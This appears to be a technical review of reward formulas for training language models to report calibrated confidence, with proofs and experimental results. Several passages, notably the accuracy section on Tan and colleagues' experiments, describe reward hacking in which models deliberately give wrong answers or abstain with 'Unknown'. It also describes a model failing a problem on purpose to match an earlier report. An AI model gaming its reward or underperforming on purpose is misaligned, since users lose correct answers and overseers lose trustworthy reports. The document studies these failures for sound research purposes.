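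If h is negative everywhere, only an honest confidence maximizes the expected reward, and a higher chance of being correct always raises the expected reward. RLCR has h = −2 everywhere. The plain correctness reward has h = 0, so it meets the three conditions but gives the model no incentive to state an honest confidence.

The proof is short. With confidence q and probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q). By the first condition, its slope in q is

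p(q − 1)h(q) + (1 − p)q × h(q) = (q − p)h(q).

Where h is negative, this derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward peaks at q = p. The peak value is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), and its derivative with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). Since f never decreases and g never increases, this difference is smallest at p = 0, where the third condition ensures that it isn't negative.

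If the highest expected reward ever fell as the model's chance p of being right increased, the model could gain by making itself less accurate, which it can always do. Suppose it could be right 20% of the time, but the formula gives a higher expected reward for being right 10% of the time and reporting 0.1. The model could then answer seriously half the time, write gibberish the other half, and always report 0.1.

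Savage's curve is the peak expected reward plotted against p, and −h measures how sharply it bends. A proper rule needs this curve to be convex, and a safe formula also needs it never to decrease. The Brier loss alone gives −p(1 − p), which falls until p = 1/2 and then rises. Adding p for correctness turns it into p², which increases all the way from 0 to 1.

Any strictly proper rule with bounded rewards can therefore be made safe by adding a large enough bonus for correct answers. When the stated confidence is 0, the spherical score gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the bonus must be at least 1.

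Models usually write confidences as whole percentages, while the theorem treats q as continuous. Tan and colleagues show that this mismatch does little harm. If the model must choose from a fixed list of confidences, the best choice is always the listed value just above or just below p.

### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence of 0.4 doesn't show how the other 0.6 is divided among other possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model give several different answers, each with its own confidence. In one of their medical examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3.

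For K answers, the reward is the number of correct ones minus the average of their K Brier losses. Each answer adds 1 if it is correct and subtracts 1/K times its Brier loss. This is the weighted formula with k = 1/K, which is safe because 1/K is never above 1. Suppose only one answer can be correct and the four most likely candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A model that must give three answers does best by giving the first three, for an expected reward of 0.8 minus a third of (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09), or about 0.63. But the weight on calibration shrinks as the list grows. With three answers, misstating one confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.03, compared with 0.09 under RLCR.

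### From penalties for wrong answers to confidence

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model abstain and subtract points for wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proposal of this kind by Adam Kalai and colleagues. The scorer announces a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

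This penalty makes the announced threshold the break-even point. A model with probability p of being correct expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is zero when p = t and positive when p is larger. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer, while one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

A single threshold shows only whether p is above or below it. Wu and colleagues first announced a different random threshold for each question, but this hardly changed the model's behaviour. They then had the model state a confidence q, and counted it as answering at every threshold up to q and abstaining at every higher one. The reward is an average over all thresholds.

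Suppose each threshold t gets the weight 2(1 − t). These weights add up to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. A correct answer earns 1 at every threshold up to q, so its average reward is

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q².

A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of the same thresholds, so its average reward is

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

These are exactly the two rewards in RLCR. A model trained with RLCR is in effect taking the test at every threshold at once.

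The weight 2(1 − t) puts all the tests on the same scale. Without it, the strictest tests would dominate the average, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. Wu and colleagues rescale each test so that a correct answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1. This multiplies the original rewards by 2(1 − t) and adds 2t − 1. The added term averages to zero over all thresholds, so counting the rescaled tests equally gives the same formula.

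Other weights give other formulas. If the weight w(t) sets how much each threshold t matters, a correct answer earns ∫₀^q w(t) dt and a wrong one loses ∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt. Tan and colleagues prove that the resulting formula is safe whenever w is continuous and never negative and the first integral is finite. They also prove that every safe formula has this form, except that a constant may be added to each reward, provided the constant for correct answers is at least as large as the constant for wrong ones.

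This gives another explanation of why the logarithmic score fails. The score corresponds to a weight proportional to 1/t, whose integral from 0 is infinite. Wu and colleagues make it usable by leaving out thresholds below some small ε or above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a correct answer given with 50% confidence earns 0.85 and a wrong one earns −0.15. At 99% confidence, they earn 1 and −1.

A developer may prefer no answer to a poor one, for example when people might spread a false claim. A formula that fails the safety test can then be useful. If the bonus for correctness in RLCR is 0.8 instead of 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p² − 0.2p. This is negative when p is below 0.2, so the model does better by writing "I don't know" with a confidence of 0. By choosing 0.8, the developer sets a threshold of 20%, but never learns how likely the model was to be right on the questions where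 it abstains.

### When errors in one direction cost more

All strictly safe formulas make honest confidence the best report, but they differ in how much they penalize misstated confidence. If the true chance is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is the integral from p to q of (t − p) × (−h(t)). Under RLCR, −h is always 2, so the loss is (q − p)², which is the same whether the report is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. If −h increases with confidence, overstating leads to a larger loss than understating by the same amount, and if −h decreases, it leads to a smaller one.

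Tan and colleagues say a formula has an underconfidence bias in the first case and an overconfidence bias in the second. One formula with an underconfidence bias, from a separate group led by Sean Wu, comes from averaging Kalai's penalty over all thresholds with equal weight and no rescaling. It gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues built a family of formulas with an overconfidence bias, in which a parameter sets the strength of the bias. The table compares these formulas with RLCR for a model whose true chance of being correct is 0.7. All three score a correct answer with full confidence as 1 and a wrong answer with zero confidence as 0.

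| Formula | Loss from reporting 0.9 | Loss from reporting 0.5 | Reward for a wrong answer at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 0.130 | 0.047 | −3.62 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.98 |
| Overconfidence formula (parameter 4) | 0.018 | 0.024 | −0.58 |

As the parameter of the overconfidence family grows, its formulas approach the plain correctness reward, which does not penalize misstated confidence. As the parameter shrinks to 0, they approach RLCR. A matching family runs from RLCR to the equal-weight formula.

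This asymmetry would not matter for a model that always found the best report, even if the model were unsure of its own chance of being correct. If it thinks its chance on a question is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, only the average, 0.7, affects its expected reward, so 0.7 is the best report under all three formulas. Tan and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry matters when a model has this kind of doubt, but the doubt isn't enough by itself.

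The asymmetry does matter if the model's reports scatter, which is likely because it writes them by random sampling. Suppose the model can control only the middle of its reports, and each report lands 0.2 above or 0.2 below that middle with equal probability. If its true chance is 0.7, the best middle under RLCR is 0.7. Under the equal-weight formula it is 0.6, because the high reports lose so much reward, and under the overconfidence formula it is about 0.74. Incomplete training could have a similar effect if the model corrects errors with large penalties before those with small ones. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the confidence of trained models mostly leaned in the direction expected from the formulas.

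If people will act on an answer only when the model is nearly certain, confident mistakes do the most harm, so a formula that penalizes overconfidence more heavily seems the better choice. But a wrong answer at 99% confidence then receives a penalty of 3.62 instead of 0.98, so errors in the answer key also do more damage to training.

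## Whether scored rewards have made language models calibrated

A scoring rule can make honest confidence the best report, but training may still fail to teach a model to report it. Most experiments so far have used small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The main exception is the earliest experiment, which didn't use a scored reward.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

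In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers. They sorted the questions into types, such as subtraction with numbers of a certain length, and measured how often GPT-3 answered each type correctly. They then trained it on examples to state that percentage as its confidence. If it solved 44% of the questions of one type, the target was 44% for every question of that type, including the ones it got right. This is the best report for a forecaster who knows only the type of question. Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but training on examples was easier to run on OpenAI's service.

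The training set had about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. One test set used multiplication and division, and another had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. In the table, the constant report is the single confidence that would have scored best on the training questions.

| Source of the confidence | Several correct answers: Brier loss | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier loss | Calibration error |
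|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to state it | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Constant report | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| GPT-3's probability for the text of its answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |

The training transferred fairly well to the questions with several correct answers. GPT-3 was right much more often on these than in training (a median of 65% against 21% across question types), and its stated confidence rose too, though not enough. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than the constant report, and the probability it gave to the text of its answer did better than both.

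Murphy's decomposition shows that the trained model could tell easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but lost that gain by putting its confidence at the wrong level. A constant report has no resolution, so the base uncertainty was about 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146. The trained model's miscalibration added at least 0.19² = 0.036 to its score, so its resolution must have been at least about 0.036 + 0.146 − 0.155 = 0.027.

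### Results on the training task

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. RLCR's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the Brier loss. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of them. They trained a second copy of the model with the correctness reward alone, and it stated its confidence only when tested.

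The correctness reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% but left an expected calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would have the same calibration error, since it would be wrong 37% of the time. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03. In a second experiment with 15,000 maths problems, the calibration error was 0.26 under the correctness reward and 0.10 under RLCR, with accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7%.

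The improvement came mainly from the reward, and less from RLCR's written analysis of possible mistakes. When Damani and colleagues added this analysis to the model trained on correctness alone, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error was 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long.

Wu and colleagues derived the same formula from penalties at every threshold and trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, an American school competition. The smoothed calibration error was 0.56 under the correctness reward and 0.18 under theirs. Accuracy was 36.1% and 39.5% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance with so few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which suits a model of this size better, the error fell from 0.22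 to 0.03.

Puri and colleagues got less consistent results with RLCR, using Qwen3-8B on three tasks. With single answers, the calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.02 on medical diagnoses and from 0.48 to 0.13 on a harder version of HotpotQA, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on short Python programming tasks.

When the model was trained to give three answers, each with its own confidence, the error for the first answer was 0.01 on the diagnoses and 0.37 on the programming tasks, but 0.31 on HotpotQA, much worse than with single answers. The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward penalizes this, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the model produces, and it apparently seldom produced lower totals.

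### A second confidence for the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model report a confidence q in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract a multiple of (q − r)² from the RLCR reward when the answer is correct, and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. These penalties are meant to make the model confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

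Three models were trained on maths problems and tested on six maths benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error was 0.40 with the correctness reward, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.18 with RL-ARC. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it was 0.32, 0.16 and 0.15, respectively.

The new terms have a side effect, however: the formula is no longer strictly proper. Suppose both multiples are 1 and the answer has probability p of being correct. For any q, the best r is pq, and the extra penalty then averages p(1 − p)q². The expected reward becomes

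2pq − q² − p(1 − p)q²,

which is highest at q = p/(1 + p(1 − p)). A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore report 58%. With multiples of 0.1 it should report 69%. Some of RL-ARC's advantage over RLCR may come from this downward push, which helps a model that is still overconfident and would harm one that was already calibrated.

### Better sorting or just the average?

A model that always reported its average accuracy ō would be calibrated but have no resolution. The table compares that model's Brier loss, ō(1 − ō), with the Brier losses of trained models on their training tasks or similar ones.

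| Test and model | Reward | Accuracy | Brier loss | Loss from always reporting that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| Three maths sets, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.198 |
| BeyondAIME, Qwen3-4B | RLCR formula | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Six maths sets, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.25 | 0.248 |
| Six maths sets, Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.23 | 0.246 |
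| Six maths sets, Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.13 | 0.224 |
| Medical diagnoses, Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 55% | 0.24 | 0.248 |
| Harder HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 17% | 0.16 | 0.141 |
| Python tasks, Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 27% | 0.53 | 0.197 |

In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the Brier loss fell from 0.37 under the correctness reward to 0.21 under RLCR. Always reporting 62% would have given a loss of 0.235, so most of the improvement came from the model no longer claiming near certainty. The medical diagnoses are a more extreme case. The calibration error was only 0.02, but a doctor would learn little more from the model's confidence than from knowing that it is right 55% of the time.

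The results on BeyondAIME and for Qwen3-8B on the six maths sets are much better, with losses well below what reporting the average alone would achieve. Part of the result on the six sets may come from recognizing which benchmark a question belongs to, because some are far harder than others. That can't explain the BeyondAIME result, because BeyondAIME is a single benchmark.

Researchers often measure this kind of sorting by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidences carry no information. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found 0.50 under the correctness reward and 0.69 under RLCR. On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues found 0.79 and 0.90. So resolution usually improved, but the amount varied a lot between models and tasks, and a low calibration error gives very little indication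 of how large the improvement was.

### What happened to accuracy

The theory of safe formulas predicts that some rewards will teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with many formulas. The table gives accuracy after training on three question sets: HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and the maths sets BigMath and DeepMath-103K.

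| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 for correctness, double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
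| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% |

The Brier loss alone destroyed the model's ability to answer, as the theory predicts, and some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the double weight, a model should give up wherever its chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy on HotpotQA fit that pattern, falling by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones.

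The theory predicts much less well on the maths sets. Only a third of the hard BigMath answers were correct, so the double weight should have made the model give up on many of those questions, but it kept trying. On DeepMath it gave up on every question, even the easy ones. We can tell from the incentive where a model could gain by giving up, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. A model that rarely gives up at first may never earn the reward for it, while one that gains by giving up on most questions may start doing it on all of them. This is a guess, and Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking appears.

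Safe formulas mostly preserved accuracy. The exception in the table is the one that weights all thresholds equally, under which accuracy fell 20 points on the easy DeepMath questions. Since that formula gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, the loss more likely came from a difficulty in training.

RLCR can also reduce accuracy. When Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, its accuracy was 59.5% with the correctness reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. RLCR lowered accuracy by two points on one of their two Qwen models and by less than one point on the other. The claim that scoring confidence does not reduce accuracy is therefore sound as a theorem about the best possible report, but only approximately true of trained models.

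Asking a model for several answers can make its first answer less accurate. In experiments by Puri and colleagues, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43% when the model gave three answers instead of one. On the programming tasks, however, the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

### Transfer to other tasks

Whoever gives the rewards can check reports on the training task, so it is more useful to know how a model does on other kinds of questions. The next table shows the average calibration error on tasks outside the training data. The first two rows come from Damani and colleagues, and the others from Lee and Lee.

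| Model and training data | Other tasks tested | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 6 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 6 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 6 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

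In every row, training with the correctness reward made calibration worse, and training with the scored rewards made it considerably better. On the other tasks, accuracy under RLCR was within a few points of accuracy under the correctness reward.

But an error of 0.2 is still large. On the other tasks, the Qwen2.5-7B model that Damani and colleagues trained on maths had a Brier loss of 0.28. Reporting its average accuracy, 51%, every time would have scored 0.25. When Lee and Lee trained the same model, RLCR also gave 0.28, and RL-ARC gave 0.26. Two models did better than they would have by always reporting their average accuracy. The HotpotQA-trained model scored 0.21 against 0.246, and Qwen3-8B with RL-ARC scored 0.23 against 0.25.

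Wu and colleagues trained a model on maths and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The trained model answered only 5.8% correctly. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, which they note is close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model. They conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects a model knows little about.

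This seems too generous. An error of 0.46 at that accuracy implies an average confidence of around 50%, and the model's Brier loss was 0.341, while reporting 0 every time would have given a loss of only 0.058. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence for transfer. So the model learned something general about which answers were more likely to be right, but it didn't learn how rarely it was right about obscure facts.

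A model's confidences in different answers to the same question may also be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be correct, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals under RLCR were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on other tasks, though less so than after training on correctness alone. RLCR scores each response separately, so it doesn't directly penalize this inconsistency.

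### Cheaper ways to get a calibrated confidence

A developer could adjust a model's reported probabilities without changing the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every report by one number, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. Dividing by 3 turns 0.99 into 0.82 and 0.9 into 0.68. The method takes almost no computation and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

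Rescaling keeps the order of the reports, so it can't add resolution. After training on correctness alone, the stated confidences in the HotpotQA experiment had an AUROC of 0.50, so rescaling them could have done little better than reporting the average accuracy for every answer. The probability that the same model assigned to the text of its answer looks more promising, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but a calibration error of 0.36. These probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones but were at the wrong level, which rescaling can correct. Damani and colleagues did not compare RLCR with a rescaled version, which would have been a demanding test.

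Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, limit the adjustment when fitting the scale. Without a limit, if the model happened to get every question in the fitting set right, the best-fitting value would tend to 0 and push all its confidences to certainty.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a second model to read each answer and estimate the chance that it is correct. Damani and colleagues trained one of the same size as the first. On their maths tests it had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), and accuracy stayed at 72.9% because the first model didn't change. RLCR matched that AUROC only after a warm-up in which the model imitated written analyses of uncertainty for 500 problems. With the warm-up, RLCR's accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. Lee and Lee also found that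 a separate estimator had a better AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B (0.72, against 0.58 for RLCR and 0.60 for RL-ARC).

The separate estimators did worse on unfamiliar tasks. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the estimators' AUROC dropped to 0.51 and 0.57 for the two Qwen models, barely better than chance. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because one model does both jobs and can share internal information between them, or because its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves. They showed that the written analysis helps, but didn't otherwise test these explanations separately. For a payer whose questions all come from one known class, a separate estimator looks like the better choice if there is enough compute to run it.

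Some training methods produce an estimator as a by-product. The method Wu and colleagues used for most of their models trains a "critic", a network that predicts the reward a response will get. Under the correctness reward, that prediction is the probability that the response is right, and the critic learns it by minimizing squared error. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the confidences that the RLCR formula produced. On SimpleQA, it was 0.67 compared with 0.46, so here too the separate estimate transferred less well.

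### When the developer knows the answers

For statements that the evaluator supplies, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. Suppose a model gives probability q_a to each option a on a fixed list, and y_a is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A reinforcement-learning method could draw an option at random using these probabilities and give a reward of y_a − q_a. Averaged over the draws, the update to the model is

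Σ q_a (y_a − q_a) ∇ln q_a = Σ (y_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − y_a)²,

where ∇ is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to raise a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is half the step that directly reduces the Brier loss. Antunes and colleagues, who credit an earlier open-source project with noticing this, conclude that a developer who knows the answers should minimize the loss directly. The result is the same on average, without the noise from random draws.

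Their own system chooses among listed options and writes no text. Reinforcement learning is still useful when the developer can grade only the answer the model gave. It is also useful when the model reasons in writing before it reports a probability, because the reward then has to shape the reasoning too. Neither reason applies when a model gives a quick probability that 999,983 is prime.

### Figures for leading models

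Wu and colleagues also asked several large commercial models for their confidence. These are the results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | Loss from always reporting that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.436 | 0.248 |

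Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy and the worst calibration, and its AUROC of 0.56 means that its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 was the only one of the four whose reports scored clearly better than always reporting its average accuracy would have. On BeyondAIME, it had a calibration error of 0.16 and a Brier loss of 0.208, only slightly below the 0.218 it would get from always reporting its accuracy of 68%. The 4-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained had a lower loss there, 0.161, though it solved far fewer problems.

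These four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *HLE-Verified* reports calibration figures for some newer models, but on questions chosen because earlier models failed them. The table also doesn't show whether any of these four models was trained with a scored reward, so GPT-5's better result isn't evidence for or against such rewards.

### Confidence before and after the calculation

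Most of these results concern the confidence a model states after working on the problem, rather than its forecast of a fact it has not yet computed. A model that divides 999,983 by every prime below 1,000 can report a probability of 1 that the number is prime, and be perfectly calibrated on questions of this kind. Its score would not show whether it would have reported a sensible 0.145 before doing the divisions.

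In the experiments with RLCR and RL-ARC, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives its confidence. Even the shortened version of RLCR, which omits the analysis of uncertainty, keeps the reasoning that leads to the answer. After a long calculation, the confidence is mostly an estimate of whether the model's own work is correct. This is useful because the model often can't check the result, but good calibration may depend on clues that appear only during the calculation, such as a contradiction halfway through or two methods that agree.

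The GPT-3 experiment comes closest to a test without calculation. GPT-3 gave each answer immediately, with no written working, and then its confidence. It was still judging an answer it had already produced, but it had little opportunity to check it. Lin and colleagues asked whether it relied only on obvious signs of difficulty. They built a simple statistical model from the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written, and trained it on the same targets. On multiplication and division, this model had a Brier loss of 0.177, compared with 0.127 for GPT-3. On questions with several correct answers the losses were nearly equal, 0.297 and 0.290. (GPT-3's losses in the main comparison were 0.155 and 0.220, so none of these differences is very firm.)

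GPT-3 also became almost as well calibrated with 50 worked examples in its prompt as it did after the full training. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it already had some internal measure of how hard a question was for it, and only had to learn to express it.

The critic could in principle supply a forecast at any point, even before the reasoning begins. Wu and colleagues measured its calibration only at the end of a response, but they also tracked how its estimate changed during the response. The estimate fell when the model reached a contradiction and rose when the model confirmed a result, but it did not fall at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. It seems to follow the visible progress of a calculation and to miss errors that haven't yet produced a visible problem.

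They also tried to get a confidence for each step of the written solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. They used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. Multiplying the step confidences worked less well for judging individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution but doesn't identify the suspect step. With the minimum, the AUROC for single steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. This shows that a model rewarded only for the final result can learn something about parts of its work that nobody graded during training, but the model had still done that work before it reported its confidence.

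On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.20 with reasoning switched on and 0.32 with it off. Accuracy hardly differed, at 30.8% with reasoning and 29.9% without. Reasoning seems to have helped the model judge its answers better without helping it find many more correct ones. SimpleQA tests recall, though, so the gap could be larger or smaller for mathematics.

A direct test would ask for the probability first, let the model calculate, and then score the earlier report. If the question is whether the model will solve a problem, the choice of reward matters even more, because the model can still control the result after reporting a probability. If it reports 0.3 and the reward is the negative Brier loss, solving the problem earns −0.49 and failing earns −0.09, so the model gets a higher reward by failing. Under RLCR, a model that reported confidence q earns 2q more by solving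 the problem than by failing, so it still gains from solving it whenever q is above 0.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by supplying the statements. The evaluator could then limit the model's computation, by allowing no written reasoning or only a fixed number of words, and test whether resolution rises as the limit is raised while calibration holds at every level. The divisibility table for numbers near one million has this pattern. The experiments on trained models give little evidence on whether a language model would reproduce it.
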